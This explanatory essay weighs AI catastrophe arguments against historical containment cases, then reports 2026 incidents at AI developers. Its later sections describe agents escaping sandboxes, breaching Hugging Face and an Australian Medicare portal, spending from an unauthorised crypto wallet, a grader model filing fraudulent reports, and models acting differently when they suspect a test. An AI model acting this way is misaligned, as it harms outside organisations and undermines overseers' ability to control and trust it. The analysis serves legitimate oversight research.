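Bostrom's example depends on a person who wants to cause destruction, but another argument requires only a mistake. It concerns superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made this argument forcefully in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022).

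Engineers normally make a new technology safe by learning from its failures. But a superintelligent system whose goals conflicted with human survival could prevent people from switching it off or trying again. Developers would therefore have to get its goals right on the first attempt where failure would be fatal. They could practise on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky expects many methods that work on those to fail on more capable ones. A system that understands its situation might also behave well in tests because it knows the testers can still change it.

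The argument directly challenges survivability. It also challenges noticing, because the warning signs might be missing. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, answered it in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people may not get a second chance after a catastrophic failure, but argues that they can still learn something useful before it. Researchers can produce deception or attempts to seize control in weaker systems, study what causes them, and see which remedies work. Weaker AI systems can also help with the research.

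How much this helps depends on how capability grows and how well lessons carry over. If systems improve gradually, each generation resembles the last and developers get many chances to learn from failures they can survive. After a sudden jump, those lessons could be misleading. Christiano's reply also requires developers to act on what they find, which may mean stopping while their competitors continue. The starting assumption is also open to dispute, because intelligence may not give a system the power to defeat everybody. The system still needs money, equipment and cooperation, which people can withhold. This objection is stronger for a system in a restricted setting than for one that already runs much of the economy.

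### Decisive and accumulative risk

The last two arguments describe an event after which recovery is impossible. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks this picture is too narrow. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she calls the risk of such an event decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have withstood.

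Her scenario combines manipulation, security failures, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. False information, for instance, makes people distrust their institutions, while automation puts many of them out of work and cyberattacks interrupt services. When the power grid then fails, a government that has lost public confidence struggles to respond. No single AI system had the collapse as its goal, and an investigator who looked at each harm separately might have judged it tolerable.

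This case challenges reactive management more than a sudden takeover does, because at first each harm seems to satisfy the four assumptions. People survive it, notice it, find a cause and make some repair. But they may not notice that each repair leaves them with less money, trust or attention for the next. In the earlier formula, the harms that people survive raise the hazard rate for later years.

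The natural reply is that societies can handle slow harms because these leave time for elections, new laws and better technology. Earlier generations recovered from wars and depressions that did far more damage than AI has done. An argument that serious social problems could become an existential risk has to show that the harms reinforce each other faster than institutions repair them, and that the final collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh describes a scenario in which both are conceivable, but does not measure either one.

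Still, the reply depends on institutions remaining able to respond. Wildavsky, who trusted that ability more than most, thought people could overload institutions by asking them to deal with everything. A government that manages AI harms reactively would therefore have to track how long repairs take and how many remain unfinished, as well as how bad each new incident is.

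## What earlier technologies show

Mustafa Suleyman told Heuer (2024), in *AI and society*, that "the whole historical drift of technology is that it has never been contained". Stone tools, fire, the printing press and electricity all spread and improved. His book *The Coming Wave* counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies (those with uses throughout an economy), all of which spread around the world, according to the review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, a wiki summary of the book, mentions attempts to stop the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle (a weaving device), and wider resistance to foreign technology in Tokugawa Japan and under China's Qianlong emperor, none of which worked in the long run.

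This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a technology counts as general-purpose only once people use it widely, so a list of such technologies can't include one that somebody held back. Suleyman also defines containment in terms of control, and a technology can spread without escaping control. Airliners, which he cites as a success, fly almost everywhere. Mitcham and Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology, add that professional historians would find his picture of successive waves simplistic.

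It is more useful to take cases in which people tried to control a technology, or chose not to, and see what happened.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, though early attempts to control them failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear work. According to one work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Secrecy failed too. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, although American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

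Most experts once expected nuclear weapons to spread widely. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. According to Carl Robichaud's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, in Asterisk, a secret study by Kennedy's defence secretary named eight states that might get them by 1973, including Sweden, Australia and Japan. Four of the eight eventually did, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Moeed Yusuf's Brookings paper *Predicting Proliferation* found that they had spread consistently more slowly than most experts expected.

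The spread of nuclear weapons was easier to limit because a state needs specialised plants to make highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without the bomb promised not to acquire it and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear work. At first the treaty was weak. France, China and India stayed out, and India tested a device in 1974. In response, exporters agreed on a list of equipment that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. After inspectors found a secret programme in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA wrote a stricter agreement, which 140 states have accepted. In 2024 IAEA staff made more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

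People disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave it none, arguing in *Waltz Responds* that most countries feel secure enough without the bomb. Robichaud also thinks most states chose to go without, but he points out that policy shaped the choice. American and Soviet guarantees made allies safer, export controls and the threat of sanctions made a bomb programme more expensive, and a norm against having the bomb grew up around the treaty. If Waltz is right, the case reflects weak demand for the bomb more than successful containment. That would make it a poor guide to AI, which nearly every government and large company wants.

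Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has been expensive. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war broke out on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The Pentagon put the second war's cost at $29 billion by mid-May. Moody's Analytics put the cost to American taxpayers and consumers at $132 billion or more by late June, according to Fortune's *How much did the Iran war cost* (2026). President Trump said that stopping an Iranian bomb was the only thing on his mind, but the war probably had other motives too, so not all of its cost should be attributed to enforcement.

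The 2025 bombing delayed Iran's enrichment program by destroying or badly damaging most of its plants, but it also reduced what inspectors could see. They have not been back to the bombed sites since. In November 2026 the IAEA did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

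The treaty has also done little about the weapons that already exist. The nine states held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The last treaty limiting the Russian and American arsenals expired that February, and in May the review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

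Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and luck may be part of the reason. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes 13 cases of near use between 1962 and 2002. In 1979, for example, American warning staff mistook an exercise tape for a real attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another scare. The report concludes that individuals, often ignoring protocol, prevented disaster several times. But *"On the brink"—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge were, with rare exceptions, careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Chatham House (2022) acknowledges that researchers still disagree about what counts as a near miss.

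The absence of nuclear use since 1945 doesn't by itself show whether the system was fairly safe or reckless but lucky. If the chance of use had been 3.6% every year, the world would still have had about a 5% chance of going 81 years without it. At 0.1% a year, that chance would have been about 92%.

### Reactor containment buildings

A reactor containment building, a gas-tight shell that keeps radioactive material in if the core fails, is an unusually clear example of an expensive barrier that people built before the kind of accident it was meant to contain. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a Reactor Safeguard Committee from 1947, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*. The country's first full-scale commercial nuclear plant opened ten years later.

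Financial incentives, as well as caution, contributed to reactor safeguards. Federal siting rules required a utility to acquire the land for an exclusion zone around its reactor. Better safeguards meant a smaller zone, so utilities pressed their suppliers to design safeguards into the containment system, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, an online history of the early nuclear industry.

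At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped, and the reactor shut itself down. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open while the control room instruments showed it closed. Cooling water escaped as steam. The operators, who had no gauge for the water level over the core, thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

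The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the containment building held almost all of the radioactive material. It puts the average extra dose for the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray. The building's designers only had to know what it must keep in, and did not have to predict the stuck valve, the misleading instrument or the operators' mistake.

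The accident only partly supports Wildavsky's case for trial and error. American regulators learned a great deal from it. They changed operator training and control room design, required plants to report significant events at once, and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. But they could learn from the accident at a tolerable level of harm because a barrier had been built in advance.

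Chernobyl shows how much harm an accident can do before people learn from it if the reactor has no containment system. The Soviet reactor, which had none, exploded in April 1986 and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The comparison with American reactors is imperfect, because the Chernobyl reactor had a different design and the explosion was so violent that an American containment building might not have held it. Containment structures also don't always stay intact, and those at Fukushima did not in 2011.

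### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules under which riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them.

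Some bans remained, including those on cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and DNA containing toxin genes, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That paper proposes halting work on superintelligence and cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists will sometimes accept prohibitions voluntarily. The US National Institutes of Health wrote guidelines in 1976 for the laboratories it funded and began relaxing them within a few years, as experiments revealed less danger than people had feared.

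This is about as fast as containment can happen, and it worked without inspectors or a treaty. But the biologists had advantages. Public grants funded much of the field, so a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its money. Hardly anyone was selling products yet. And the restrictions only delayed most researchers, who could later do the work in a safer way.

It is hard to say how much harm the rules prevented. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research from those years, but one would expect that whether the rules worked or the danger never existed.

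### US controls on encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. At the start of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. Officials argued that strong encryption would let criminals hide their messages from the police. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon turned up abroad. The federal government investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. It also tried to get backdoors into encryption products so that it could always read private messages.

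The export controls on encryption failed because border checks could not stop software that anyone could copy at no cost, and because foreign programmers knew the same mathematics. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that protesters wore T-shirts printed with encryption code. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the export limits. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the retreat to court rulings and executive action. There was also commercial pressure, because online shops and banks needed strong encryption.

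Criminals did get strong encryption, as officials had warned, and ransomware gangs now use it to lock their victims' files. But the export controls also did damage. To sell abroad, American firms had shipped versions of their software with deliberately weak keys. In 2015, 15 years after the policy ended, researchers found that many web servers still accepted those keys, so an attacker could break into connections that should have been secure.

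### Internet security since the Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Fewer than 100,000 machines were probably online at the time, according to *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (CERIAS, 2023) by Eugene Spafford, who analysed the worm when it appeared. The usual rough estimate is that it infected 6,000 of them. The worm destroyed no files but slowed machines severely and caused millions of dollars in damage, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *1988 Morris Worm*.

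The 1988 Morris worm was close to an ideal test of reactive management because the harm was obvious and survivable. Investigators traced the worm to its author, who became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and was sentenced to a fine, probation and community service. Administrators closed the specific security holes it had used. The US defence research agency DARPA set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team to give internet users a central contact for security problems, according to APRICOT's *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center*. The Department of Energy had its own team by February 1989.

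People didn't correct the way they built systems. Spafford reviews the lessons of the 1988 worm and finds that few were learned. The worm could move easily between machines that trusted each other, and companies still build networks that let an intruder do so. It exploited programming languages that do not stop a program from writing past the end of its allotted memory, and programmers still use them. Organisations still hide break-ins, which slows everybody else's response. One attack can also hit more machines now, because fewer kinds of operating system are in use. Several of the remedies were older than the worm; Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had published the main design principles in 1975.

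#### What came after each round of harm

The other defences arrived one at a time. In September 1995 two students showed how to break the encryption in Netscape's web browser, and the next month the company started the first well-known bug bounty, paying outsiders who reported flaws. Most large software firms took another 15 years or more to copy it.

Microsoft adopted a regular patching schedule after several worms had spread through its software. In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web servers using a flaw that the company had patched about a month earlier. Nimda followed in September. Microsoft made security a company priority in January 2002, but in January 2003 the Slammer worm exploited a flaw that the company had patched six months earlier. That October Microsoft began releasing patches monthly so that customers could plan their repairs. This helped, but customers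 could still leave the patches uninstalled. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware shut down parts of Britain's health service through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months before.

In all of these cases, a defence existed when the attack came, but many victims had not installed it. They were exposed because installation was slow, and better ways of finding flaws would not have fixed that.

Automated testing perhaps has the best record. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it fails, and symbolic execution works out mathematically which inputs lead to which parts of the code. Researchers had fuzzers around the time of the Morris worm, but routine use came much later. Google began continuously testing widely used free software in 2016, two years after the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that a large share of websites relied on.

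Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and that anyone, including criminals, could download them. Defenders still gained more, because they had better access to the systems under test and paid for much of the tools' development. On this view, society has already adapted to one jump to superhuman flaw-finding without restricting anything.

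#### What it achieved and what it did not

The reactive approach kept the internet going while it grew from fewer than 100,000 machines to billions. It allowed banking, shopping and nearly everything else people now do online. A cautious regulator in 1988 could not have approved these uses in advance, because nobody had thought of most of them. Single attacks also reach a smaller share of the network than they once did. The Morris worm hit at least 6% of it in 1988, if the usual estimate is right. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in 2017, a tiny fraction of 1% of those online.

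Absolute losses, by contrast, grew. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, cost more than $10 billion by a White House estimate. It reached its first victims through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, a channel meant for delivering repairs. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime for 2024. That figure is a poor measure of insecurity, because much of it was fraud, which needs no software flaw, and many victims never report their losses. Even so, it does not suggest that the problem is nearly over.

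The World Economic Forum's *30 years ago, the world's first cyberattack set the stage* (2018) judges the internet of 2018 much larger but not much more secure than that of 1988. Its example is Mirai, software that took over huge numbers of poorly protected devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. Three college students wrote it to get ahead in the game *Minecraft*. Culprits have also become harder to find since the 1988 attack, when Robert Morris, who had launched it, grew worried and sent out apologies and warnings himself.

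Kapoor and Narayanan treat this history as a success for resilience, while Spafford treats it as a long failure to learn. They agree more than this suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful, that worms did billions of dollars of damage, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also think government action might have reduced the harm. The two views differ mostly because they use different standards. The internet did very well compared with a collapse or a ban, but badly compared with what engineers already knew how to do.

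#### Why it has not ended

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose programmers introduce *a* new flaws a month, and defenders each month repair a fraction *r* of all the flaws that are open. The number of open flaws, F, stops changing when repairs equal new flaws:

rF = a, so F = a/r

If 100 new flaws appear each month and defenders repair a fifth of all open flaws each month, the number of open flaws settles at 500. If defenders become twice as fast, it falls to 250, but if the amount of new software then doubles too, it returns to 500. Faster repair lowers the number, but this kind of reactive period ends only if people nearly stop introducing flaws or repair them before anyone can exploit them.

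Software makers have kept introducing security flaws. Phones, cloud services and cheap internet-connected cameras each brought new code, often from firms with no experience of security. Spafford thinks people usually put convenience first. Shavell's argument about liability also applies. Software licences generally disclaim responsibility for flaws, so most of the loss from a bad product falls on someone other than its maker. The European Union adopted its first general security law for products containing software, the Cyber Resilience Act, only in 2024.

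Attackers also adapt, which the equation leaves out. When operating systems became harder to break into, criminals turned to using stolen passwords and tricking employees. Ransomware gave them a reliable way to make money from almost any victim. Spafford points out that the field still lacks good measures of progress, so a company can't easily tell which spending helps.

### Comparing the cases

| | Physical bottleneck | Number of actors | Visibility of violations | Was the first failure survivable? | Time until stable rules |
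|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Nine armed states, and about two dozen that keep some capacity to build a bomb | High for tests, lower for secret plants | The spread to a second state was; a nuclear war might not be | About 30 years; now weakening |
| **Reactor containment buildings** | The reactor and its fuel | A small number of licensed operators | High | Yes at Three Mile Island, largely because of the building | About 15 years to siting rules in 1962; large changes after 1979 |
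| **Recombinant DNA** | Weak: ordinary laboratory equipment | A research community that depended mostly on grants | Low from outside, higher among colleagues | No known failure | About two years |
| **Encryption** | None | Anybody with a computer | Low | Yes | About nine years from PGP, ending in decontrol |
| **Internet security** | None | Now billions of users and many thousands of software makers | Damage often visible, attackers often not | Yes | None worldwide after 38 years |

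Suleyman's "never" is too strong. Reactor buildings and the Asilomar rules were containment by his own definition, and nuclear weapons are at least a partial case. In each case, a small group could withhold fuel, a licence or a grant that others needed. Encryption had no such point of control once the code was public. Internet security had few, and nobody used them much.

AI resembles different earlier technologies at different stages. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips in data centres that outsiders can find, so Robichaud suggests that computing power could serve as AI's equivalent of enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the basic techniques are public and that rivals match the leaders within months. These points can both be true, because scarce chips limit who reaches the frontier first much more than who follows. Hatz reports two further problems with the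 comparison. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would have more trouble finding them, and publishing a trained model has no nuclear equivalent.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, encryption becomes the closer comparison. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) noted that AI and encryption both consist of algorithms that run on ordinary hardware, have many legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. It suggested that governments might by default end up controlling AI in much the same way. The outcome of the encryption controls suggests that recalling an open-weight model would be difficult. The comparison is weaker for very large models, which take far more hardware to run than PGP did.

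Like nuclear reactors, AI has few leading operators, and a barrier can be built around it before one is needed. For AI, the obvious barrier is a sandbox. But a power station sends out electricity while keeping its radioactive material inside, whereas a model's useful and dangerous outputs leave by the same route. Unlike molten fuel, some AI agents have also looked for weaknesses in the barrier.

Many AI researchers would like to repeat the Asilomar conference. As at Asilomar, prominent scientists are warning about their own work before the worst has happened, and nobody knows how large the danger is. But private companies with investors, rather than a grant-giver, pay for most frontier AI. An open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models did not lead to one.

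AI-assisted hacking is the next stage of the fifth case, with the same unrepaired systems and the same customers who are slow to install updates. Other AI harms, such as job loss and deception by forged videos, also involve many actors and causes that are hard to trace, but they may have no equivalent of a patch.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The table compares only five cases on five features. The cases with a strong physical bottleneck also have few actors, so this evidence cannot separate the effects of the two. Chemical weapons, human cloning or leaded petrol could also reasonably have been included, and a different choice of cases could change the conclusions.

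Hatz's review reports similar worries about the nuclear case alone. There was only one Cold War, it cannot be rerun with a different treaty, and the surviving documents may be biased. Writers also tend to pick the precedent that suits them, as when advocates of a halt to superintelligence cite Asilomar and advocates of resilience cite the internet. Hatz nevertheless defends such comparisons, partly because a poor fit can be informative. If IAEA-style inspection depends on large plants and traceable material, it is useful to know in advance that software involves neither.

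Survivorship bias is a harder problem. Technologies that people dropped early leave little trace, so the record probably understates how often restraint works. For catastrophes, though, the record is biased toward optimism. If one of the alerts that Lewis and colleagues describe had ended in a general nuclear war, there might be nobody left to compare the bomb with AI. The internet's record has a similar gap. No attack in 38 years has disabled the people who repair the network, so there is no evidence of how repair would go if one did.

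## Tests and incidents at AI developers

Developers can change a model or switch it off on their own servers, so if they cannot keep agents within set limits there, regulators and customers are unlikely to do better. In 2026, developers published evidence on this from tests that gave a model an incentive to cross a limit and from incidents in which agents had crossed one outside testing.

### A sandbox weakened on purpose

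When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model was better at finding software flaws and less likely to leave its sandbox, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). To test sandbox escapes, Anthropic weakened the sandbox and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

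In a sound sandbox, a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one would both stay inside, and the testers would learn little about either. A weak sandbox lets them see what a model does when it could get out. The test therefore measures a model's inclination to cross a limit and says little about how strong Anthropic's ordinary sandboxes are. Both matter for the number of escapes to expect:

expected escapes = number of runs × P(usable weakness) × P(model uses it, given the weakness)

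The test estimates only the last term. If 1% of 100,000 runs had a usable weakness, a model with Mythos 5's rate would get out about 390 times, and one with Mythos 5.2's rate about 31 times. But the middle term also depends on the model, because a model that is better at finding flaws will find more of them in its own sandbox. If Mythos 5.2 found usable weaknesses about 13 times as often as Mythos 5, the improvement would disappear. An increase that large may be unlikely, but a smaller one would still cancel part of the improvement.

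Low rates also add up over time, as yearly hazard rates do. If the chance of escape is 3.1% at each opportunity, and the opportunities are independent, the chance of at least one escape passes 50% after 23 opportunities and reaches 96% after 100. A falling rate is good evidence that training can change how models treat limits, but weaker evidence that anyone can rely on the model to respect them. For example, Anthropic's intermediate model, Mythos 5.1, read files beyond its environment in outside testing, an incident that Anthropic rated as low in severity.

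### When a model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic said this makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. Britain's AISI found the same in a pre-release version. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

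A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in writing, so Anthropic also used tools that read the model's internal state. An AI judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

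How much could this distort the sandbox result? As a worst case, suppose that a model never leaves the sandbox when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share *a* of the tests. Its rate when it does not suspect a test would then be

3.1% / (1 − a)

If *a* were 43%, the rate would be about 5%, still far below Mythos 5's. If *a* were 96%, the rate would be about 78%. Neither share comes from the sandbox test, and a model that considers whether it is in a test may not act on the thought, so the 78% figure is not an estimate. But the range is too wide to assume that the 3.1% figure applies to ordinary use.

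The error could also be in the opposite direction. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may take more risks, and some of the incidents below seem to fit this. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Its awareness would be harmless if it did, but someone has to measure whether it does.

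### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also combine their tests into an overall judgement. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model acts in ways its developers did not authorise and would not have wanted. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, and it considers severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that anything would prevent the resulting catastrophe, so the case depends heavily on the first two claims. The report lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than Anthropic believes.

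In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026. They gave limited capability as the main reason, ahead of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

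If risk is low because models can't yet do much harm, it will rise as they improve, even if nobody makes a mistake. In the terms used earlier, the hazard rate then has no built-in tendency to fall. It also means that METR's verdict is not evidence that containment works.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is somewhat reassuring, although the veto means the public might never see a harsher review.

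A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of its publications. A developer may therefore be unable to tell reliably when a limit on its model has failed, even if the model usually respects that limit.

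### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers share AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that agents run by OpenAI got into the systems behind the site on 11 July 2026, and that Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but they inferred that it might hold solutions to the test.

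Two models took part. The main one was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than the version sold to customers. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

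The agents did limited damage. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers, or processing units, that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent altered a private repository, but the change never reached a released product. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity inside its research systems. On 20 July investigators linked that activity to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public a day later. Hugging Face had detected and ended the attack a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it.

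OpenAI had missed earlier chances to respond. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages on an internal server and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to a test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and added new restrictions. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages at the time.

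The eventual correction was much more drastic. OpenAI stopped the test, rebuilt the affected systems and at first blocked all outgoing network traffic from this kind of research. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Hugging Face replaced credentials, tightened controls and sped up alerts at any time of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had also gone to the police. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

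OpenAI's main security lesson is that controls must be independent. Three controls that each stop 90% of attempts together let through one in a thousand, but only if they fail independently. If the same flaw defeats all three, one attempt in ten still succeeds. OpenAI also expects criminals to copy such groups of agents, which is a separate problem from controlling its own.

### The Medicare portal and the three-month delay

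Another breach had already happened by then, though the public did not know of it. In June, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Portal, which belongs to Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Its cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), was apparently unaware of it on 24 July, when it published a notice about the risks of AI agents that used the Hugging Face breach as its example.

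The government made the breach public in late September. It said three other government systems might also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the case in a speech at the United Nations and said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government may have caused some of the delay, since emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra too (Information Age, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

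Albanese called the direct effects minor and the incident completely unacceptable, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Both judgements seem right. A statistics portal is among the less harmful systems for an agent to get into. But for about three months the government did not know about the incident, so it could not check what the agent had taken, close the route it had used, or warn anyone else.

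### OpenAI's published cases

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set up a public page for cases of misbehaving agents. Six reports in mid-September were the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October the page listed 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October. Most had occurred in May or June, but OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

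The four cases added that week all occurred in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. It rated two as critical. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first rejected its request. OpenAI did not name the government. In the other, a model that was looking up public data went on to change live systems. In a third case, on 26 June, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

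In the hospital and cryptocurrency cases, the models' written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical or permitted before they took it. In the cryptocurrency case, the reasoning described the funds as "effectively abandoned". The behaviour is therefore hard to explain as simple ignorance of the limit. Monitoring the written reasoning might be an easy way to catch such cases, and could have stopped the payment.

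OpenAI used AI models to check other AI models, with mixed results. An automated grader reviewing the hospital task marked some responses correct and others incorrect, so it did not consistently flag the problem. In the October case, the misbehaving model was itself a grader, and it tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such traffic.

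### Incidents with Claude models

On 30 July Anthropic also reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. The search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

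All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the environment connected to the open internet. A model that believed its instructions would have mistaken a real company's computers for part of the exercise.

That explanation does not cover a case that AISI reported on 4 August. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network and deliberately given it internet access, as was AISI's usual practice then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer gives models internet access in these tests.

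### What the counts measure

These numbers can look contradictory when they appear side by side in the news, but they count different things.

| Number | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
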